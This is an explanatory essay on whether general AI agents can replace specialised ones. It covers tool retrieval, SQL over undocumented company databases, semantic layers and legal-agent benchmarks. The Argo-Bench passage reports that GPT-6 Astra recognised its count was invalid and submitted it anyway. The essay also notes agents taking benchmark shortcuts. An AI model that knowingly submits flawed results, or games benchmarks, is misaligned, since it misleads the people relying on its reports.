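Letting the agents work longer didn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues made agents continue until they had used a set amount of text, then repeated this with increasingly large limits. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and agents got some questions wrong with a long limit that they had answered correctly with a short one. The accumulated history seemed to interfere with the original reasoning, although some of the variation was random because each run started afresh.

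Newer models have superseded all ten, and there is some reason to expect them to cope better. In an OpenAI test, models must find the right one of eight similar passages in a text of about 500,000 to a million tokens (a token is about four characters of English). GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a passage is easier than deciding which of two similar tools suits a vague request, so we can't infer from this score how much Astra's performance would drop on General AgentBench. But being better at finding passages does make a model less likely to overlook a tool because the list is long.

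### Retrieving a shortlist

Developers can avoid much of the problem by showing the model fewer tools, and with a large enough set they have to. The schema for `book_container` takes up around 200 tokens. If that is typical, Toolathlon's 604 tools would take up about 120,000 tokens. At the price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens, reading them once costs about a dollar. Rereading stored text costs $0.20 per million, or about 2.4 cents for each later step. That is affordable for many tasks. But Zapier's public integrations offer more than 66,000 triggers and actions, and at that size their schemas would take up over 13 million tokens.

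With retrieval, a separate search program picks a few tools that seem relevant and puts only their schemas in the model's input. AutomationBench uses a simple keyword search, which ranks schemas by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. If the freight company's tool were called `reserve_box` and its description never mentioned containers, a search for "book container" could miss it. Xu and colleagues describe several methods that address this problem. For example, ToolDreamer has a language model write a description of the ideal tool for the job, then searches for real tools that resemble it. Re-Invoke rewrites the user's request from several perspectives.

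Retrieval limits the agent because it can't call a tool that never appears in its input. Suppose a task needs five tools and each search finds the right one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent searches once for each tool, it will find all five only 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). An agent that notices a poor result can search again with different words, which AutomationBench allows. It will often notice when nothing suitable comes back, but it is less likely to notice when a tool looks right and isn't the one the company uses.

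AutomationBench's scores show that an agent can start with no tool schemas and still finish about half of a difficult set of tasks. This is fairly good evidence that a general model can make its own connections to tools, at least when the tools have clear descriptions. The scores don't show how much retrieval helps, because every model on the leaderboard uses the same search.

### Loading definitions on demand

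The agent can also select tools itself. Beam did this in about half of its training, by requesting full schemas from a list with one line per tool. In MCP-Zero, a similar system described by Xu and colleagues, the agent requests the schemas it needs as the task develops. A single search at the start can't respond to needs that appear later. For example, an agent may not know that it needs a currency converter until it opens an invoice and finds the amount in yen.

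If each tool's one-line description takes 20 tokens, the list for Toolathlon's 604 tools needs about 12,000 tokens, and five full schemas add another 1,000. The total is about a ninth of the original 120,000. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how well the descriptions are written. For a very large collection, even one line per tool is too much. Zapier's 66,000 triggers and actions would need about 1.3 million tokens, so the agent would have to search first and then load definitions.

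A company with 30 tools probably needs neither method. The problem matters most for a general agent meant to replace many vertical ones, because it would have all of their tools. A vertical agent's short tool list is a form of retrieval done in advance, and a general agent could get the same benefit by loading the freight tools only for freight requests.

### Writing code to call any API

An agent that can write and run code doesn't need a separate tool definition for every operation. It can read an API's documentation and write the request itself. AutomationBench's second tool is a minimal version of this, since it sends any method, address and content that the agent chooses. Full code can also combine many calls and process the results before the model sees them. For the freight company, an agent might look for heavy bookings from Rotterdam like this:

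```python
bookings = api.get("/bookings", status="open")
heavy = [b["reference"] for b in bookings
         if b["origin"] == "NLRTM" and b["weight_kg"] > 20000]
print(heavy)
```

With 3,000 open bookings, the model reads only a few reference numbers instead of every record, but it also won't see what the code missed. Many APIs return long lists one page at a time. If this one returns 100 bookings per page, the code checks only the first 100 and prints a short, believable but incomplete answer. A careful agent would check the documentation for page limits or compare the number of records with the expected total.

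*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after testing agents that work through a command line on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT requests), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company accounts, stock and orders). ServiceNow had 83 MCP tools and 61,000 pages of documentation, and ERPNext had 7 tools and 5,410 pages. A fixed set of tools can easily leave out something the documentation covers, and an agent restricted to those tools then can't complete tasks that need it. The researchers deliberately left the MCP tools unchanged to see how such agents perform in ordinary conditions. A company that wrote better tools for its most common tasks might get a different result.

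The evidence is clearer that APIs help agents that would otherwise click through web pages. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. One system, Hybrid-Agent, let the models call more than 2,000 documented, human-written APIs for the sites as well as click and type. GPT-5's success rate rose from 36.5% to 49.9%, and the other four models gained 12.4 to 19.6 points. The sites averaged 437 APIs each, so the models made good use of a large collection. The gains were smaller, 3.4 to 8.2 points, on a related test whose tasks depend more on images.

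The format of a tool call can also affect accuracy. Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models should state in ordinary language which tool to use, and that other code should then produce the structured call. In a July 2026 replication with 14 models and 8,560 trials, this raised accuracy from 47.4% to 62.3%, cut critical errors from 755 to 51, and used about a quarter fewer tokens. Smaller models, reasoning models and models without built-in tool calling gained 24 to 43 points. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have been heavily trained on structured calls, the advantage was smaller or reversed. Plain language therefore looks most useful for companies that run small open models, and much less useful for a general agent built on a frontier model.

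### Tools that agents write for themselves

If an API doesn't exist, an agent can write its own tool. It might work out how to search a website's orders by clicking through the pages, then save those steps as a function for next time. A general agent that did this well could build its own connectors for systems that no vendor supports. Lou and colleagues compared two systems of this kind with the human-written APIs in Hybrid-Agent. WALT had GPT-5-mini write about 8 tools per site, and SkillWeaver had the older GPT-4o write about 88. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on WebArena when it had the tools:

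| Model using the tools | Human-written APIs | WALT's tools | SkillWeaver's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |

Generated tools helped consistently only when the model using them was clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. Lou and colleagues varied which model wrote the tools. On the discussion forum, tools written by GPT-4o lowered GPT-5's success rate from 47.4% to 37.7%, while tools GPT-5 had written itself raised it slightly, to 48.2%. The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, improved with tools from any of the three models that wrote them, and most with GPT-5's. The tools seem to pass on the ability of the model that wrote them, which helps little when the model using them already has that ability.

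Tool design also matters. SkillWeaver tried to pack whole tasks into single functions, such as one that searches for products and marks them as on sale. These functions had complicated logic and often depended on the page being in a particular state, and the models never called a large share of them during the test. Lou and colleagues recommend simpler tools that cover common actions and work well together, leaving the reasoning to the model. They also warn that a large library can add more tokens and even more steps than it saves.

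The systems differed in more than their tools, so the gains don't show which system is best. Without any tools, GPT-5 scored 36.5% in Hybrid-Agent, 39.2% in SkillWeaver and 52.9% in WALT. WALT without tools beat Hybrid-Agent with all its APIs, which reached 49.9%. Better code around the model raised the score at least as much as 2,000 APIs did, though combining the two might raise it further.

Models have since become much better at operating software through the screen. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, with partial credit, on a version of the computer-use test OSWorld. If generated tools mainly help models weaker than the one that wrote them, a library written by last year's model could hold back this year's model, and a company that keeps one will have to test or rewrite it after each upgrade. Human-written APIs should stay useful longer, because they give the agent direct access to the system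 rather than another model's way of clicking through it.

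## Can a general agent work with a company's own database?

Most of the tools in these tests came with documentation written for outsiders. A company's own database usually has much less, because the people who use it also built it.

Databases store data in tables, which programs usually query in a language called SQL. To answer a question, an agent has to find the right tables, match the words of the question to columns and stored values, write the query, run it, and check that the result makes sense. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an academic institution. Part of the question concerns rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms, `FCLT_ROOMS`, identifies buildings only by a key, so the agent has to look in another table to learn that the Ray and Maria Stata Center is number 32. It also has to connect rooms with the classes that meet in them. The room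 column is named `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in one table and `MEET_PLACE` in the other, and the database has no record that the two match. The finished query has more than 100 lines and six joins, which are links between tables.

### Two queries that both run

Suppose a manager at the freight company asks how many active customers it has. The agent finds a customer table, `CUST_MST`, with a status column that contains "A" in many rows. But the finance team doesn't count accounts that it has suspended for unpaid bills. Everyone in finance knows this, and nobody has written it down. Here are the agent's query and the one finance would use:

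```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM CUST_MST WHERE ST_CD = 'A';
-- 12,400

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM CUST_MST WHERE ST_CD = 'A' AND SUSP_DT IS NULL;
-- 9,850
```

The agent's figure is 26% too high, and running the query can't reveal this because both queries are valid. The booking server rejected an early date because a programmer had built in a rule about dates, but this database has no rule about what "active" means. An error message would expose a misspelt column name, whereas here the agent just gets a believable number. (The number isn't wrong for every purpose, either. The sales team may well want to include suspended accounts.)

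*Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between queries that run and queries that give the right answer. It tests SQL that includes AI functions, such as one that labels product reviews by sentiment. Claude Opus 4.6's queries ran without error 99.4% of the time but gave the right answer only 70.3% of the time. Of four agent frameworks that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, DSR-SQL was the only one whose queries always ran, but it had the lowest accuracy, at 62.2%. Some of the gap probably comes from errors in the benchmark, since 7 of 30 sampled questions that three strong models all failed showed signs of a faulty reference answer.

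### Missing definitions and competing records

According to *SynthCorp* (2026), which describes a platform for simulating company data, companies often leave new tables undocumented or keep business definitions in documents that never reach the data catalogue. In its examples, a status code of 4 means a voided order, and a memo excludes staff-discounted sales from revenue. An agent that only added up the sales table would wrongly count both as revenue. It could find at least the memo by searching the company's files.

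A company may also hold several versions of the same figure. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional financial-technology company whose records sit in simulated versions of Salesforce, Zendesk and other products. When the question or a document stated every rule and the agents could run code, the four strongest of six models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. The researchers then added eight questions that each depended on a fact no document stated, and gave agents three attempts at each. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of the 24 attempts. The best agent with GPT-6 Astra was right in 13, and no agent with any of the other four models was right in more than 6.

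The two hardest questions required choosing between similar records when nothing in the data identified the right one. In one, a customer had received several renewal offers and signed only one, and the agent had to work out which offer was still valid on the signing date. The agents answered correctly once in 72 attempts at these two questions. Fable 5.1 and Astra made fewer tool calls on them than on the other six questions and never declined to answer, so they probably found a plausible record and stopped. The strongest models were much better at calculating from records than at identifying which record the company relies on, but this was a small test of one invented company, and nobody measured how well a person would do with the same systems.

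### Spider 2.0 and its answer key

The best-known benchmark for company-style databases, *Spider 2.0* (2024), looks almost solved. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's o1-preview completed 21.3% of the tasks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% by 24 September 2026.

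Few of these databases are private, though. Two-thirds of the questions use public datasets from Google's BigQuery, and Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that tutorials and textbooks document the benchmark's public sources. On the benchmark's website, *Spider 2.0*, XLANG Lab describes the Snow version as having "well-prepared database metadata and documentation". The lab also says it released all the reference answers in December 2024 so that teams could grade themselves, but teams can also use those answers to tune their systems.

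Many of the reference answers were also faulty. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with published reference queries and found errors in 76 of them (62.8%). In a sample from BIRD, an older benchmark, they found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%). These counts include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. In both benchmarks, the most common problem was that annotators misunderstood the data or the schema. The annotators made the active-customers mistake in several BIRD questions about schools, where they dismissed as useless a column that separates schools from school districts, so their queries failed to filter out the districts.

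Correcting such errors can change which agent looks best. After Jin and colleagues fixed a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the agent CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and some of the 16 agents moved up or down nine places. Spider's maintainers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, so the 62.8% error rate doesn't necessarily apply to the 96.7% score, and it's unclear how many errors remain. In the old version, an agent could pass seven of the questions only by removing quotation marks that the question didn't mention, and a team could learn quirks like that from the published answers.

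### Private and simulated warehouses

Chen and colleagues built the BEAVER benchmark from three private data warehouses with 812 tables in total, belonging to an academic institution, a research laboratory and a residential facility. Real query logs supplied 254 of its questions. A model drafted the other 8,874 from patterns in those logs, and experts checked them. The best score on it was 11.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ReFoRCE harness. The same harness had scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0-Snow with OpenAI's o3.

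Unwritten business knowledge explains only part of that low score. ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% across seven models on simple queries that needed such knowledge and 7.2% on complex queries that didn't. GPT-5.2 reached only 30.1% even when the researchers gave it the right tables, columns, joins and business facts, plus a breakdown of the question. Long, nested SQL was evidently a large part of the difficulty, and newer models can probably write it better. BEAVER has also had faults. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that found duplicate values in supposedly unique keys in an early release, along with questions whose reference query was null.

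Argo-Bench tests newer models on a simulated data warehouse, so the right answers are known. The warehouse models a New York food-delivery company with 81 million orders and holds 7.5 billion rows in 235 tables. The agent has to act on what it finds, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or filing a forecast. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%. Many tasks also require statistics or optimisation, so the scores don't measure database skill alone. Opus averaged 90.0 points out of 100 on finance tasks but 35.3 on forecasts.

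In many of the failures, the agent's analysis was sound but measured the wrong quantity. In one task, the agent had to count how often couriers' phones had reported their location. The data warehouse stored idle check-ins hourly, although the app sent them every half hour, and the monthly counts were all wrong in 46 of 47 completed runs. GPT-6 Astra noticed the discrepancy and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted that count.

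Real data warehouses may be even harder. Argo-Bench has no conflicting figures and no outdated tables that overlap with current ones. The consultants who helped design it called this the most significant difference from their customers' systems.

It's less clear whether companies need a harness built specially for SQL. On the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78 in a basic harness and 61.43 in one from the delivery company Meituan. But in Liu and colleagues' test, a minimal agent with three general tools scored 69.0%, while three specialised frameworks using the same model scored 62.2% to 68.6%. On BEAVER, two specialised methods did worse than showing the model a few examples. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the methods' built-in examples, which were designed for simpler databases.

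### Exploring the data and asking the user

An agent can check the data for how a company defines a term before it answers. One Argo-Bench task depended on who counted as a member of a subscription programme on a given day. When a member's card was declined, the benefits ended after seven days, but the contract stayed open for weeks. Most of the agents that failed relied on the contract dates. GPT-6.1 Sol also used those dates at first, but started again after finding 1,057 orders that should have received a member benefit under that rule and hadn't. Opus 5.5 worked out the seven-day limit from the orders.

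The same approach could work for the customer count. If finance's last quarterly report showed about 9,800 active customers, an agent that compared its count of 12,400 with the report would have reason to look for a missing condition. In a similar *Era by Eon* question, an old report listed the results of a calculation without its rules, and the agents with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra recovered the rules in all 12 attempts. However, that question specified which report to start from, and the manager who asks for active customers probably won't mention one.

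Asking "Should I include suspended accounts?" would be quicker, but the agent first has to notice that there is a choice. *GROUND* (2026) found that agents don't reliably recognise an undefined metric or decide to ask about it, and that their performance depends on the model. The user may not know the finance department's rule either. The right information can help a lot. In a set of Argo-Bench tasks about cutting courier bonuses, the average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when agents were told what the bonuses were for and that the data included cases where the company had withheld them at random.

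### Learning from past queries

Old queries show how staff use a database. If finance's analysts always add `SUSP_DT IS NULL` when they count customers, an agent can do the same. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that learns a database's structure entirely from logs of past queries, without documentation. Its queries ran 95.7% of the time, and in 70% of comparisons experts preferred it to a method that searches by similarity of meaning. Neither figure measures how often the answers were right, and the query that returned 12,400 would count towards the 95.7% because it ran.

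*Beyond the Harness* (2026) measured how often results were correct on 300 BEAVER questions. Distilling past queries into short reference cards worked about as well as showing the model the raw queries. Supplying both scored highest, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Query logs also preserve people's mistakes. If most staff have wrongly counted every row marked "A", an agent that learns from the logs will do the same.

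### A maintained layer of definitions

The company can also write its definitions down in one place and keep them up to date. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and the physical database. For the freight company, one entry might look like this:

```yaml
active_customers:
  owner: finance
  description: Customers with open accounts, excluding suspended ones
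  sql: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM CUST_MST WHERE ST_CD = 'A' AND SUSP_DT IS NULL
```

Even a short document can help a general model answer questions about a company's database. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked three frontier models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a 4-kilobyte file of definitions. The file raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points and mattered far more than the choice of model. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, but they have published their code and data.

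In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026), an independent researcher, used DABStep, a set of questions about payments data, to test whether the gain comes from the definitions or from the software that delivers them. The hard questions mostly depend on knowing that an empty field in the fee table means the fee applies to every value, not that the value is unknown. The column names don't reveal this rule. Ye wrote a file of definitions that agents could look up one at a time, then made a copy with all the explanations removed. On hard questions, the explanations added 26 to 36 points for each of four models. The lookup tools without explanations added 0 to 5 points for the two weaker models and 14 to 15 for the two stronger ones. With both the tools and the explanations, the best model's score rose from 37.0% to 77.4%.

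When Ye pasted the same knowledge into one long prompt, however, the models included all the necessary fee conditions in their queries at most 9% of the time, compared with 39 to 98% when they could look up the rule. Ye also turned the definitions into ready-made database views, which gave the right answer on all 176 questions they covered but couldn't answer the rest. On those 176 questions, the weakest model with the definitions scored 39 points lower than the views, and the strongest scored 5 points lower. A capable model therefore depends less on someone preparing each calculation in advance, but it still needs the definitions.

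The definitions had no detectable benefit for questions outside their subject. Ye could also take them from an existing manual, but the freight company would have to interview its finance team and update the entry whenever finance changed its rule.

### Is the layer a vertical agent?

Ye ran the same file unchanged on four families of models, so a general agent can use a layer of this kind as easily as a specialised one can. But the layer can also become part of a specialised harness, as in *GROUND*, where software enforces approved definitions instead of leaving the model free to ignore them. It can also become tied to one model. Ye quotes the developer of a system that scored 100% on DABStep, who says its tuned material is "coupled" to the model that runs it.

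Someone would still have to write the definitions if the company bought an agent built for its field, because even an experienced vendor can't know in advance how the company counts its customers. The vendor could charge for collecting and maintaining the definitions, but the contract or file format might then stop the company from using them with another agent.

Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the knowledge missing from their fictional company as a handful of facts an employee would learn in the first weeks. They propose giving agents a written store of such facts but haven't yet tested how much it would help. A real company with hundreds of tables would need a much longer list, and its staff may not realise a definition is missing until two reports conflict.

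## Do general agents match agents built for one field?

A general agent that has a company's definitions could still do worse than an agent built for the job. In the closest comparisons, general agents roughly tied with specialised ones at web research and coding, but specialised procedures raised scores by several points in puzzle games and legal work. Few of these comparisons were fair to both kinds of agent, and the result with the largest gap is weak evidence of ability.

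### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a vendor's freight agent handles 90% of bookings correctly and a general agent handles 80%. The difference might come from the specialised design, a newer model, an easier set of bookings or ten times as much computing per booking. The vendor may also have connected its agent to the carrier's list of sailings that accept batteries, which the general agent didn't have. A fair comparison gives both agents the same backbone model, tasks, budget and access to information. Any remaining difference comes from the harness, including the procedures the vendor has built into it.

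Specialised and general agents rarely attempt the same tasks. One example is penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found the gains from specialised systems hard to compare because the evaluations use different benchmarks.

The tasks should also be new to both agents. *AI Agents That Matter* warns that agents take shortcuts and overfit to benchmarks, and a developer who tunes an agent for a single benchmark has more opportunity to introduce these problems. Running many agents on the same tasks is getting easier. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* puts tasks from many benchmarks into one format, so any agent and model can attempt them through the same software. A full run of its 82 hard tasks costs a few hundred dollars for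 a frontier agent, so cost isn't much of an obstacle, at least for agents that outsiders can install.

### General tools for research, coding and office work

*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, into a general agent called OpenHands-Versa. OpenHands could already edit files, run commands and Python code, and read web pages as text. OpenHands-Versa adds a web search tool, a viewer for files such as PDFs and presentations, and screenshots of web pages with the clickable parts labelled. It also prompts the model every ten steps to summarise its progress and plan ahead.

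They ran this agent unchanged on three benchmarks. GAIA asks research questions that require web searches and reading files. SWE-Bench Multimodal asks for bug fixes in user-facing JavaScript software, with images or videos of the problem. The Agent Company simulates office work at a software firm. With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa scored 51.16%, 34.43% and 33.14% respectively, which Soni and colleagues describe as leads of 1.3, 9.1 and 9.1 points over earlier published results. Those earlier results came from other models, however. This table compares agents that used the same one:

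| Benchmark | Model | OpenHands-Versa | Other agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.16% | TapeAgents, 47.18% | +3.98 |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.66% | Agentless-Lite, 25.34% | +2.32 |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.33% | OpenHands, 31.72% | −0.39 |
| The Agent Company | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.86% | OpenHands, 26.29% | +4.57 |

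OpenHands-Versa beat TapeAgents by 12 tasks out of 301 and Agentless-Lite by 12 out of 517. It was run only once on each benchmark, so chance could explain both leads. On a separate set of GAIA questions, it scored 57.0% with Brave's search and 64.2% with Tavily's, a bigger difference than either lead. Its lead over TapeAgents could therefore come from better search results rather than a better agent.

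Soni and colleagues go too far in concluding that specialised agents for these domains "provide no practical benefit", though a tie is good evidence that a few general tools can be enough. Ordinary OpenHands, the narrower agent, matched OpenHands-Versa at fixing front-end bugs for $0.76 a task instead of $1.95, partly because it didn't process screenshots. A company that only needs bug fixes would save money by using it. The other agents were open-source research systems, not commercial products for an industry such as law or freight. Soni and colleagues list law and database management among the areas they didn't test.

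They also argue that specialised agents do badly outside their own area. Their example is OWL, a research agent that completed 4% of The Agent Company's tasks. But OWL used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and an early version of OpenHands completed just 8.6% with GPT-4o. The older models probably account for much of the gap between OWL's 4% and OpenHands-Versa's 33%.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the near-ties may not hold for current ones. Using the same model also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the model may suit only one agent's harness. In a later test, GPT-5 raised OpenHands-Versa's GAIA score to 67.11%, but on The Agent Company it completed only 26.29% of tasks, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. Soni and colleagues suspect a mismatch with the harness, which keeps only the latest web page and discards GPT-5's reasoning after each step. Earlier models often wrote their findings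 in text that stayed in the input, but GPT-5 often left them in its reasoning, so it lost them and repeated finished work until it ran out of steps.

### Zero per cent on four tasks

*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) tested four general methods of prompting a model, including ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions. All four scored 0% at replacing out-of-stock products, writing code for an API, shopping online and planning trips, while agents designed for these tasks scored between 66.7% and 100%.

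Their own explanation suggests that the general agents lacked access to information more than ability. They say the general agents didn't know the product catalogues, the API signatures (the names and parameters of an API's functions) or the travel constraints, and made up API calls. The specialised agents had such knowledge written into their code. Without a catalogue, even a capable model can't know which replacement products a shop sells. A fair test would give the general agents the catalogue and the API's documentation, as AutomationBench lets agents search for the schemas they need.

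Other details make it hard to tell what the experiment measured. ReAct answered factual questions in 9.8 milliseconds at a cost of $0.000. Madiraju and Madiraju attribute the low cost to cached retrieval, but a large language model normally takes much longer to write an answer. They don't name the model behind the general agents. The specialised agents also did well outside their fields. The travel-planning agent scored 41.7% at debugging code, while the general agents scored zero. Knowledge of travel can't explain that, so the specialised agents may have been better connected to the benchmark's software.

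There were only three runs per condition. For three of the specialised agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 100%.

### When no information is missing

Rodionov tested a general agent and a specialised one on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, giving both the same facts and the same model. The score combines how many levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs, compared with a human reference.

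The specialised agent's harness sorted observations by level and attempt, made the model keep a written account of how each game worked, and restarted the game after a loss. The general agent could have done all of this itself, since its instructions explained levels, attempts and restarts and allowed it to reorganise its files freely. Rodionov also built a version of the general agent that differed only in that a script restarted lost games and the model was told not to restart them itself.

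| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 | 34% |

The restart rule was simple, to restart after a loss and otherwise avoid restarting. A model has to recall such a rule and apply it at the right moment in a long game, whereas a script applies it every time. Similarly, the freight company's agent might sometimes omit the declaration that the manual requires for lithium batteries, and a script that blocks undeclared batteries would catch the mistake.

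The script may also help in other ways. After each restart it sends the model a reminder of its goal, which gives the model an opportunity to rethink. It can also lead to more computing. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the version with scripted restarts used about three times as much, by Rodionov's price-weighted measure. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, it used only 11% more and still gained 7.3 points, so extra computing looks less likely to be the whole explanation there. (An agent that plays better also reaches more levels, which itself takes more computing.)

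Practice didn't reliably help either. In a separate test on mazes, the general agent with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 66.7 without practice and 58.2 after seven tutorial mazes. With GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort, its score rose slightly, from 63.3 to 65.7.

Whether the specialised agent's advantage is shrinking depends on the measure. Its lead fell from 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. But it closed 28% of the gap between the general agent's score and a perfect score in the table's first row, and 76% in the last. A company that pays for each failure may care more about the second measure.

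GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on these games, so a specialised harness could add very little, unless Astra already had one. GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly in OpenAI's set-up, though, so that set-up must have been very different from Rodionov's.

A general system might also write its own specialised procedures. In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026) had a model design specialist agents, combine the best ones and let them build up notes from practice. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this raised the score on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, from 56.3% to 62.8%. Averaged over five tests, the method beat the next-best one by only 1.2 points. The model is old, and the tests covered question answering and coding, not business software. But if the method works more widely, a company that needs specialised procedures might not need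 a vendor to write them.

### Legal work with 2026 models

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is a more direct test in a real industry. It has 1,251 tasks in 24 areas of law, and a typical task comes with 7 documents and 57 grading criteria. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) uses an all-pass standard, which counts a task as complete only if the agent's work meets every criterion.

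In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on all the tasks. Geng and Liu then added their own legal layer, Parthenon, and ran the agents again. Parthenon has 1,251 skills, 14 tools for jobs such as checking dates and citations, and over 2,300 reference entries, such as statutes, deadlines and the sections a document must have. Each agent used the same model and general harness with and without Parthenon.

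| Model and general harness | Criteria met | Criteria met with legal layer | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with legal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 68.2% | 82.0% | 1.12% | 3.36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 77.8% | 1.12% | 3.04% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 79.8% | 89.9% | 3.76% | 10.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 82.8% | 90.2% | 11.83% | 11.99% |

Every model met more criteria with the legal layer, and three of the four completed about three times as many tasks. Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model without the layer, improved only from 148 completed tasks to 150. It also took three times as many actions with the layer, so the two versions didn't do the same amount of work. But GPT-5.5's estimated cost per task fell from $1.51 to $1.29 with the layer, which suggests that longer runs aren't the only reason the layer helps.

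These gains are probably larger than a law firm would see. There are exactly as many skills as tasks, which suggests that each task had a skill written for it. Geng and Liu barred client names, facts and grading criteria from the skills, so the skills shouldn't contain answers, but a firm's next case won't come with a procedure prepared for that kind of task. Tasks held back from development would give a better estimate. *GRPO Didn’t Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, a student project by Nguyen and Reilly, used such tasks on the same benchmark and found that a specialised legal harness improved a 9-billion-parameter model more than reinforcement learning did.

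Much of Parthenon's improvement didn't involve legal reasoning. With GPT-5.5, the share of unmet criteria fell by about 10 percentage points. Fewer missing facts and fewer wrong numbers or dates accounted for 3.6 of those points, and better use of legal rules for only 1.2. Checking that a memo has the important facts and the right figures is useful in any office, so a general harness that made the same checks might get a good part of the benefit, though some checks, such as calculating court deadlines, require legal knowledge.

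A harness designed for legal work can do worse than a general one, as the specialised SQL frameworks did with databases. With GPT-5.4-mini, a basic legal harness met 60.7% of the criteria and Codex met 68.2%, although their settings may not have matched exactly. The quality of the harness seems to matter at least as much as whether it was designed for the field.

Other recent legal tests show what general models can do but don't compare them with a specialised product. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions about US law, with access to web search, case-law search and tools for reading the results. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gave completely correct answers with valid citations to 42.9% of the questions. Vals AI (2026) runs Harvey's benchmark on tasks that Harvey hasn't published. Its agents have six general tools for handling files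 and running commands, plus skills for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. Testing a legal product on those tasks with one of the same models would give a nearly ideal comparison.

Vals AI compared products in October 2025, using 200 questions about US law. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), both the legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT were at least as accurate as human lawyers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* says all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results may make specialised products look better than they are.

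Thomson Reuters tested CoCounsel, the legal agent it sells, on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. Experienced attorneys judged CoCounsel's work better than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. Alexander (2026), a vice president at the company, reports these results in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* but gives no score for a general agent on the same tasks.

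CoCounsel also draws on Westlaw and Practical Law, two legal databases that Thomson Reuters owns. A fair test of its harness would let a general agent use both. In practice, CoCounsel could stay ahead because Thomson Reuters controls the databases, even if the harness added nothing.

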